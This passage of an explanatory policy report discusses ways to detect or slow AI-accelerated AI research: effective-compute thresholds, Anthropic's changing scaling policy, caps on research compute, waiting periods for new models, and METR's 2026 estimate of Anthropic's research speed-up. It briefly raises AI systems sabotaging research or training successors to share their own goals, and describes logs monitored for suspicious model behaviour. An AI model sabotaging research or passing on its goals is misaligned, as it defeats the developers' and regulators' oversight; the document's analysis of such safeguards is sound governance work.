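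If effective compute grew 12× a year, these intervals would last about 3.3 months for OpenAI, 6.7 months for Anthropic and 8.7 months for Google DeepMind. Unlike intervals fixed by the calendar, they would shorten if progress sped up. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow 4 × 9 = 36× a year, and Anthropic's interval would fall to 4.6 months.

Anthropic loosened its approach in October 2024. It kept the 4× interval but extended the time limit from three months to six, explaining that the shorter limit had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the 6× buffer, because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

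Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The company planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of relevant material, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. It counted the fine-tuning improvements in calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for their effect. Even with full access to its own models and records, Anthropic could not yet include post-training in its measure of effective compute.

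One clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy worked as a pause trigger. If Anthropic had a model that required stronger security against theft than the company could yet provide, it would not train another model with "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as at least 1× the effective compute of the existing model. It would monitor new models during pre-training and pause any that reached that level. Effective compute was much easier to use here than it would be in a legal threshold, because one company was comparing two of its own models with its own data.

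### A threshold for faster research

The same policy used effective compute to define a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if it observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated the average yearly growth by multiplying three figures:

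4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35.

Anthropic's estimate of 35× growth per year combined growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency, and improvement after training. Two years at that rate would give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000×. If the threshold was crossed, Anthropic would have needed, at a minimum, security able to prevent theft by state-level attackers. It also expected to need a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models with misaligned goals. Crossing the threshold would not in itself have required a pause.

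The threshold depended heavily on the third figure, yearly improvement after training, which Anthropic called an informal estimate. If that improvement had been 2× a year, the baseline would have been about 24× and two years' growth about 550×. If it had been 5×, the baseline would have been about 59× and two years' growth about 3,500×, so "twice the usual pace" would have meant about six times as much growth.

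A yearly rise in effective compute also doesn't show what caused it. With the other two figures unchanged, a developer could have reached 1,000× by increasing physical compute about 120-fold. That was unlikely, but smaller bursts of spending could have brought the total closer to the threshold even if AI contributed nothing.

Anthropic has since stopped using the figure. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and gave no number for effective compute. In April, Anthropic replaced this with a doubling of the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", and the July version keeps a revised form of that test. The July version mentions effective compute only in an example, which calls it "effective scaleup". If compute and efficiency each normally grow 3× a year, for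 a total of 9×, then doubling the rate of progress would mean roughly 81× a year.

Anthropic has also dropped the 4× testing interval. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It gave no specific reason for this in its changelog. In 2025 it had warned that effective compute was a fairly new concept that it might replace. In July 2026 it wrote that its threshold for accelerated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", referring to the whole threshold, not only effective compute.

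The other two companies' later documents put more weight on capability tests. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, the company plans to run cheap tests often and rigorous "deep dives" less often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives as its first reason for the rewrite that protecting stronger models will take more planning and coordination. It does not depend on legal compute thresholds, though OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, uses them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for evaluating abilities that affect many risks, such as agency, tool use and reasoning.

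Anthropic's experience is limited evidence against using effective compute as a legal trigger. The company may have changed its testing schedule for convenience, and a metric that is too awkward for one company's policy can still be useful to a regulator. But a regulator would have less information than Anthropic had, and a company facing a pause would have more reason to dispute the result.

### Converting a speed-up into effective compute

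Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, proposed a related trigger in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) sets out the idea in more detail, though as a rough proposal for discussion. The note treats AI as very dangerous once it could triple the speed of a company's software progress, which includes every improvement other than more compute, from training algorithms and data to prompts and tools.

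The note converts this speed-up into effective compute as follows. If better methods normally halve the compute a company needs for a given capability every 12 months, then at three times the pace they halve it every 4 months. After a year, the company needs 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 as much compute for the same capability. If it kept its training compute constant, it would therefore have 8× the effective compute. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year with no extra training compute.

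Each year, A grows by a factor of g^a, where g is the normal yearly growth factor and a is the speed-up, so the result depends strongly on the baseline. In his talk, Davidson used a baseline of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5×, which becomes about 16× with a threefold speed-up. The same speed-up gives 27× from a baseline of 3× and 1,000× from a baseline of 10×.

If a company's algorithmic efficiency rose 8× in a year, progress would have sped up threefold from a baseline of 2× a year, but only 1.9-fold from a baseline of 3×. From a baseline of 10×, it would have slowed slightly. An effective-compute trigger for self-improvement therefore needs both a baseline and a current figure, measured in the same way.

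Forethought proposes comparing each company's software progress with its own pace in 2020–23. It recommends a pause, unless strong protections are in place, when a company has made three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is a plausible cause. For a company that used to halve its compute requirement every year, that means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. The long period guards against a lucky run of discoveries. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year's progress in six months would be enough. Companies would measure their progress every two months.

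Anthropic's former threshold required a larger speed-up in software progress than Forethought's warning level, although both refer to a doubling, because Anthropic's figure included physical compute. If physical compute had kept growing 4.2× a year, efficiency and post-training together would have had to improve about 240-fold, compared with a normal 8.4-fold, for effective compute to grow 1,000× in a year. Software progress would have had to be about 2.6 times as fast as before (ln 240 / ln 8.4 ≈ 2.6), most of the way to the threefold speed-up that Forethought considers very dangerous.

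Forethought also suggests turning such measurements back into limits on physical compute. A company might forecast that a model trained with 10^28 FLOP would triple the pace of its software progress and that one trained with 10^29 FLOP would make it five times as fast. Regulators could then decide what safety standards a developer must meet before it gets access to that much compute. The limits would be easy to check, but the forecasts behind them would come from the company and would go out of date as its methods improved.

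### Indexing a legal threshold

A law could set its threshold at T reference-date FLOP and apply to any training run above T / A physical FLOP, where A is the efficiency gain since the reference date. Suppose T is 10^26 and two years have passed. At the lowest published estimate of efficiency growth, 3× a year, A is 9 and the limit is 1.1 × 10^25 physical FLOP. At the highest, 60× a year, A is 3,600 and the limit is 2.8 × 10^22, or 1/400 as high. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about a month to reach the higher limit and less than two hours to reach the lower one. At the same speed per chip, even 16 chips could reach the lower limit in about seven weeks. The law would cover a modest number of large developers at the higher limit, but many start-ups and university groups at the lower one. If the lower limit were a pause trigger, ordinary training would set it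 off almost at once.

Choosing a rate between the two still leaves the limit uncertain. Their geometric mean is about 13× a year, which gives a limit of 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, but if either extreme is right, that limit is wrong by a factor of 20. The European Commission, by contrast, accepts an error of 30% when developers estimate physical compute. Almost all the uncertainty in effective compute would therefore come from A, however carefully an auditor checked C.

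Legislators would also have to decide whose efficiency to measure. With a separate A for each developer, the threshold would reflect what that company's methods can do, but the company would supply most of the evidence and would benefit from a low figure. A single A for the industry would be harder to manipulate, but it would understate the effective compute of the developer with the best methods, which is also the one most likely to be using AI to improve them. If that developer's methods were three times as efficient as the index assumed, it could train a model with three times the intended effective compute before reaching the threshold.

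Heim and Koessler considered effective compute as a basis for regulation and advised against it for the time being. They rate it as a somewhat better guide to risk than physical compute, and think regulators would need to update a threshold based on it less often. But they also rate it as harder to measure, easier to circumvent and harder for outsiders to verify. This is partly because there is no agreement on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's life to apply it. They note that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, so measuring the same model before and after those improvements could give very different results.

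Some of Heim and Koessler's objections matter especially for a pause. A trigger based on each model's own effective compute could not go off before training, because developers can measure a model's performance only once it exists. Verification might also require access to proprietary information, and publishing the results could reveal how far a company's algorithms had advanced, which might intensify competition. Regulators might not have the expertise to do the assessment themselves. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that effective compute was most suitable for companies' internal use, though they called it a highly promising metric and wanted more research on it.

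### A published index

Several of these objections are much weaker if an outside body publishes one index for everyone. Governments already do something similar with inflation. A statistical agency prices a fixed basket of goods, and tax thresholds or pensions follow the published figure, so nobody has to measure each household's cost of living. Heim and Koessler themselves suggest that effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if researchers agreed on a standard basket of benchmarks.

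Under such a system, the body would test leading models each year, estimate A and publish the new limit in physical FLOP. Developers would know the limit before starting a run and would not have to reveal anything about their methods. An auditor would compare their chip-hours with the published limit, as with a fixed threshold. The index could still be an inaccurate measure of a model's capability, but an auditor could determine whether a run had crossed the limit without resolving that question.

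*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group focused on AI, relies on similar measurements. It recommends that the US government learn to measure frontier capabilities reliably and use the results to adjust rules on how companies divide their compute. It suggests a single metric such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private benchmarks to make it harder to game, and would let third parties test internal models. It does not propose an indexed training threshold, but the same measurements could be used to set one.

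The EU AI Act already allows threshold changes of this kind, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as example reasons. Heim and Koessler argue that these two developments should affect thresholds differently. Better algorithms let a model trained with a given amount of compute do more, while cheaper or faster chips only let more developers afford that compute. An index for a pause trigger should therefore account for algorithmic improvements but not hardware efficiency.

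They also describe a simpler alternative, in which the threshold is always a fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute, such as one-tenth. Anyone who knew the size of that run could calculate the threshold without estimating A. This would be a reasonable way to select leading models for scrutiny, but it could not serve as a pause trigger, because the largest run would always be above the threshold.

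An effective-compute index also shares a weakness with inflation indexes. Statisticians have long had trouble with new products, which have no earlier price to compare with, and new AI abilities cause the same difficulty. But disputes over consumer prices are usually about a percentage point or so a year, while estimates of efficiency growth differ 20-fold. If a law prescribed the tests, the reference models and the statistical method, different analysts would get roughly the same answer, but it could still be far from the true rate.

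The basket would also have to change as models approached 100% on the older tests. Statisticians handle such changes by chain-linking, which means comparing each year with the one before and multiplying the results. Errors can multiply too, so if each yearly comparison overstated progress by 30%, A would be 2.2 times its true value after three years.

A more serious problem for a pause trigger is delay. The body can test a model only after its developer has trained it and either released it or granted access. Suppose the index reflects methods that are nine months old. If efficiency grows 3× a year, A is about 2.3 times too low by the time the limit applies. The error rises to 5.2 times if AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, and to about 12 times if AI has tripled it. The index therefore does better than a fixed threshold but shares its main fault of being least accurate when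 AI is accelerating research. Access to internal models would shorten the delay, but the body would then rely more on the companies' cooperation.

The regulator could allow for these errors by choosing a conservative estimate of A, but which estimate is conservative depends on the error it most wants to avoid. A high estimate makes it less likely to miss a dangerous model but more likely to halt an industry without good reason, while a low estimate reduces false alarms but could trigger too late. The regulator could also use both estimates to set two limits. After two years, for example, runs above 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit at 3× a year, could trigger a pause, while smaller runs above a lower limit would only have to be reported and tested. If the lower limit came from the 60× estimate, however, the regulator would have to examine every run above 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which could be an enormous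 number of models.

### What outsiders could still check

If the index were published, outsiders could check whether a training run had crossed the limit about as well as they can with a fixed threshold. They could look up the limit and check the developer's declared compute against its chips and electricity use. For released models, independent researchers could also repeat the tests behind the index, as long as the body that maintains it published them. Keeping the tests private would make them harder to game, but outsiders would then have to trust the body's results.

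It would be hard to check whether an indexed limit still corresponded to the intended capability. Current estimates of software progress leave room for a 20-fold disagreement after one year, and the most relevant evidence, which concerns the newest methods, is held inside the companies. Davidson said in his talk that rival developers can roughly see how much compute each other has, but that software progress is very hard to observe. An index would keep the threshold from becoming as outdated as a fixed one, which may be useful for a rule that only selects models for closer review. If the threshold triggered a pause, there would still be a large risk of stopping too early or too late.

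A separate, up-to-date figure for each developer would remove much of that risk, but a regulator who had such figures would hardly need the threshold. The growth rate of A is the speed of algorithmic progress, so anyone who could measure it reliably inside a company every month could see directly whether that progress was accelerating. Checking for acceleration would require the same records and access as producing the figures.

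## Limits on research compute and on the use of new models in research

A company can speed up its research without a larger training run, so several proposals from 2026 would limit the share of its compute it may use for research, or limit which of its models may help build new ones. These rules target the self-improvement loop more directly than a training-compute threshold does, but outsiders would have to know what the company's chips were doing to check compliance.

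### How a company would account for its compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Dean and Larsen work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that made the August proposals on pacing US companies. Their plan would have a company log every job that runs on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also include the code, the datasets, any AI agents the job started and the agent, if any, that started the job. For a request to a model, the log would show which model answered, how much text it processed and whether that text was later used in training. The company would also keep the transcript, unless it had agreed not to store the customer's data.

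Next, the company would use AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate capabilities research from everything else. Capabilities research includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of this work. It therefore includes the failed experiments and exploratory work that the European Commission leaves out when counting training compute.

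The company would also convert its use of different chips to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Suppose it uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers and 40,000 newer chips for research. Research takes 50% of the total if each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and 62% if each counts as four. Either ratio could be defensible, because a new chip may be 2.5 times as fast at one kind of work and four times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish the ratios they use.

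The company would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify it. Each disclosure would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a made-up company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
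| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking customer use for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, so the company's full capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%.

### A cap on capabilities research

With such accounts, a regulator could cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, or a company could cap its own. In the version of the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the delay to put a more durable policy in place.

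The delay would probably be limited, because the cap is a share of the company's total compute and the permitted amount grows as the company buys more chips. Going from 64% to 15% at first cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If total compute grows fourfold a year, research compute returns to its old level after about 13 months, or about 16 months with threefold growth.

While it lasts, the cut should slow research whether compute or labour is the scarcer input, because it reduces the compute used for both experiments and AI researchers. If AI did all the research and both inputs fell 4.3-fold, research effort would also fall 4.3-fold in Whitfill and Wu's formula, whatever the value of σ. With Forethought's value of 0.6 for λ, algorithms would then improve at about 42% of their earlier pace. The effect would be smaller while people still did much of the research, because the cap does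 not limit their work. As algorithms improved, the company could also run more AI researchers within the same 15%.

A cap on research also avoids a weakness of rules that only delay training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this weakness a software overhang. A company that has to postpone its next run can keep improving its methods while it waits. The accumulated improvements may cause a sudden jump in capability once the run goes ahead, and rivals may steal them before then.

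A permanent cap needs no trigger, so nobody would have to detect the onset of self-improvement. Lifland calls this unconditional pacing, and gives the example of a 10% cap throughout the period of rapid progress. Companies would have to give up some research from the first day, even if AI was contributing little. A conditional cap would apply only after some event, such as a model passing a capability threshold, which brings back the problem of choosing the event. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, favours a conditional approach. It would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and encourage any company that exceeded one to move compute and staff to other work, such as developing new applications.

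Compute accounts could provide a trigger. The total compute used for capabilities research would not show how much of the work AI was doing, but the logs would record which agent started each research job. An auditor could use them to calculate the share of research compute used by jobs that AI agents started, and check whether it was rising. This share would be better evidence of delegation than any training-compute figure, though it would not show that research had become faster. Dean and Larsen do not include it among the figures they want companies to publish.

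### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed minimum shares instead of a cap. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, a tighter limit than the 15% cap. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause, which they suggest as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training could resume.

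If measurements showed capabilities rising too quickly, the government could require developers to devote more compute to customers or safety, leaving less for research. This would base the limit on measured progress instead of a forecast, but the limit would tighten only after developers had trained the more capable models.

Work would count towards the safety minimum only if the company published its code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors could then check for publication without having to judge whether the work was really about safety. A company would have little reason to disguise valuable capabilities research as safety work if its rivals could read the results. However, rivals would also get any safety method that made models more capable.

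Extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in an economic model. In the model, taking compute from capabilities research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. A rule that takes compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would be 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it would be 25%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

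This result challenges the view that most of the benefit would come from slowing research. However, the regulator in Gan's model can delay any capability only until a deadline, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of a long pause. The result also depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) suggests that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, which is 36 points lower. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 6.5 points per unit of ln C, where C is effective compute, a 36-point gain corresponds to roughly a 250-fold increase in C. ptd concedes that the demand is too weak, but defends it as something companies might accept and a precedent for stronger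 rules.

### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities compute. They argue that the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute labelled as something else. They define capabilities compute as compute with "any" positive effect on capabilities, but they exempt research whose effect is "minimal" and internal model use whose effect is not "significant". A small fix to a program that both safety and capabilities teams use would count as capabilities compute under the first wording but probably not under the other two.

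In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities activities would be simple and hard to evade. They still want exemptions, partly so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and partly because public access to models spreads power and information. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if auditors found the definition too hard to apply.

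Safety work that also raises capability is a common difficulty for these limits. For example, a safety team might train a model to find hidden faults in code written by other models. The company could use it to catch sabotage, or as a reward model that teaches the next system to write better code. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research, which would close a loophole. But the safety team would then have to compete for the 15%, and might prefer less useful projects because they were exempt. Gan finds that committing to fixed shares in advance has little downside, except where safety work also advances capability.

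A conversation with a customer counts as customer use unless the company trains on it, directly or after paraphrasing it. A company might decide in June to train on conversations from March, which would make its March disclosures wrong. If customers used 51% of the compute and the company later trained on a tenth of their conversations, about 5% of its compute would move into the capabilities category, a third of what a 15% cap allows.

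The use of internal coding assistants is hard to classify because the same engineer may use one both to speed up training code and to repair the billing system. The log would link a session to any research job it launched. But if a researcher only asked the assistant which experiment to try next, there would be no job to link to, and a reviewer would have to read the transcript.

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for a cap, which is meant to restrict the largest uses, but less so when looking for signs of self-improvement, since one short conversation could produce an idea that halves the cost of training.

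### Waiting periods for new models

Other proposals would restrict which models can do research. One of Lifland and colleagues' August options would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. This would slow progress and delay when AI systems could sabotage research or train their successors to share their own goals. Lifland and colleagues recommend choosing either this rule or the minimum shares, not both.

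Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a shorter wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for US legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, although he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. According to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

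Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. It may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that safety and security teams can use the new model during those two weeks.

A waiting period is more restrictive when models are improving faster. If effective compute grows 12× a year, as in the earlier example, a nine-month wait means the newest model a company may use for research has about a sixth of the effective compute of its best model. The table gives the gap for each proposal at that growth rate and at 36× a year, the rate if AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress.

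| Waiting period | Gap at 12× a year | Gap at 36× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.10× | 1.15× |
| 60 days | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| 90 days | 1.8× | 2.4× |
| Nine months | 6.4× | 15× |

These figures assume smooth growth, but new models arrive in steps. Even so, they show an advantage of a waiting period over a fixed compute threshold. The waiting period becomes stricter when research accelerates, without anyone having to measure the acceleration. With a 14-day waiting period, though, the gap is small at either pace.

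Häggström, who wants companies to stop developing such systems altogether, makes a similar point about the 14-day wait. If six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, six waits would add only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that research stops during each wait, but the company could continue its research with the previous model.

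Häggström also criticises Amodei for making the longer wait conditional on competitors doing the same. Waiting longer would have a considerable commercial cost. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though he was discussing a separate decision to postpone pre-training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. That delay could create the software overhang Lifland describes, but Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, which may slow its capabilities research.

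In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo, the usernames of two people who co-wrote the August proposals, judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits. They think the choice is close enough that if one is clearly more feasible politically, advocates should back that one.

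### What auditors would have to check

A waiting period may not be easier to check than a cap, even though it seems to need only a date and the name of a model. As a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected, it is hard to say when training ends. If the waiting period starts when pre-training ends, it may be over before post-training has finished. If every update restarts it, a model that receives weekly updates never becomes available for research. Amodei's version also needs a test for "significantly greater" capabilities, which a company might avoid by making many small improvements.

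Auditors would then have to find out where the company was using the new model. Lifland points out that they would need to inspect all internal computing and make sure that employees were not using the public version for research or relying on a competitor's newer model. They would have to account for every chip, since a hidden cluster could run the restricted model. Anthropic's trial and Amodei's proposed law also require the same difficult classification as a cap, because they restrict only research that improves capabilities.

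A ban on all internal use of new models would avoid the need to classify research. Auditors would only have to establish which models had run. One technical method that could help is sampled recomputation, mentioned in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026), in which an inspector repeats a sample of the recorded work to see whether a permitted model produced it. This could identify the model but not the purpose of the request. A total ban would also keep safety teams from studying the new model, which is presumably why Anthropic exempts them.

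Under a cap, auditors must confirm that the recorded jobs are labelled correctly and that no jobs are missing. To help check the labels, Dean and Larsen propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt research projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the exempt research compute went to capabilities research, the chance of drawing no mislabelled project would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 55%, though the company would face a new draw with every disclosure. The check works only if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise a wrong label.

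Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

Executives might lie, or employees might hide work from them. A company could also move research to outside computers or choose convenient labels without anyone lying outright. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial filings or another channel with stronger liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves.

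The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists compute allocation among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying workloads are not ready for use in a treaty. These assessments may differ because they assume different levels of access for the verifier. An auditor inside a company can read its logs and question its staff, but a rival government would want proof that did not depend on the company's records.

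Some of that access already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and describes a plan for independent evaluators to monitor such figures from inside the company. But the arrangement is voluntary, and another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog warned that a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then narrow the evaluators' access once an audit might lead to limits on its training. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and auditors of AI companies would need a similar right before a pause could depend on their figures.

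## Measuring the acceleration directly: the case of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to some of its internal records so that METR could estimate whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had already published a figure for the speed-up that would call for stronger protections. The exercise therefore resembled a trial of a direct trigger, although no pause depended on the result.

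### A threshold of twice the earlier pace

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, the threshold for automated AI research is reached if models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

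The new rate has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The second comparison prevents a company from reaching the threshold merely by recovering from a slow year. The rate refers to how fast the models' capabilities improve, not to researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling the pace of progress.

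Anthropic's plans for this threshold concern security, monitoring and testing. For example, the company would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that even the developer's own chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if other developers do not.

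### From "not yet" to "met"

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with research speed and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

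The next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than two times.

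METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is 1.5% below the threshold. Nobody can measure research speed that precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its threshold already. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

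METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after the period it covered. If the pace of progress had doubled, those days would have brought as much progress as seven months did before.

By then, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its next statements appeared in the prospectus. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had made this mistake before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it said that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

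Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It could therefore write on 9 November, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The policy allows the company to act on expectations because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is finished. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

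### How METR measured the pace

METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The team studied training data and metrics, benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, staffing figures and employee surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse requests for information, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

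The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025, then combined this result with other evidence, much of it unpublished, to reach an overall judgement.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
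| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4× |
| Overall judgement of most of the team, for well-specified tasks | About 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. A capability score has no natural unit, so an analyst must assume how task difficulty is distributed. A different assumption can make recent gains look larger or smaller relative to earlier ones, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

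Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly before late 2025, so using that period as the baseline could exaggerate the later acceleration. That may be why the estimate falls to 1.4× when METR includes other companies' models. EconoTimes also mentions overfitting, where a developer's models do better on the benchmarks than their general ability would justify. The tasks in the index have easily checked answers, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to capabilities as a whole.

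Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could have argued that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Adding the newer, unreleased internal models made this explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7× to about 1.9×. METR also learned when most Anthropic employees could first use each model, so it could put the unreleased models on the same timeline as the rest.

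A legal trigger at 2× would need a rule for handling this uncertainty. METR's result would have triggered a pause if regulators acted whenever the 95% interval included two, but not if they required the central benchmark estimate to reach two or the whole interval to be above two. People who accept the same evidence can also disagree about the threshold itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

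### Separating AI's contribution

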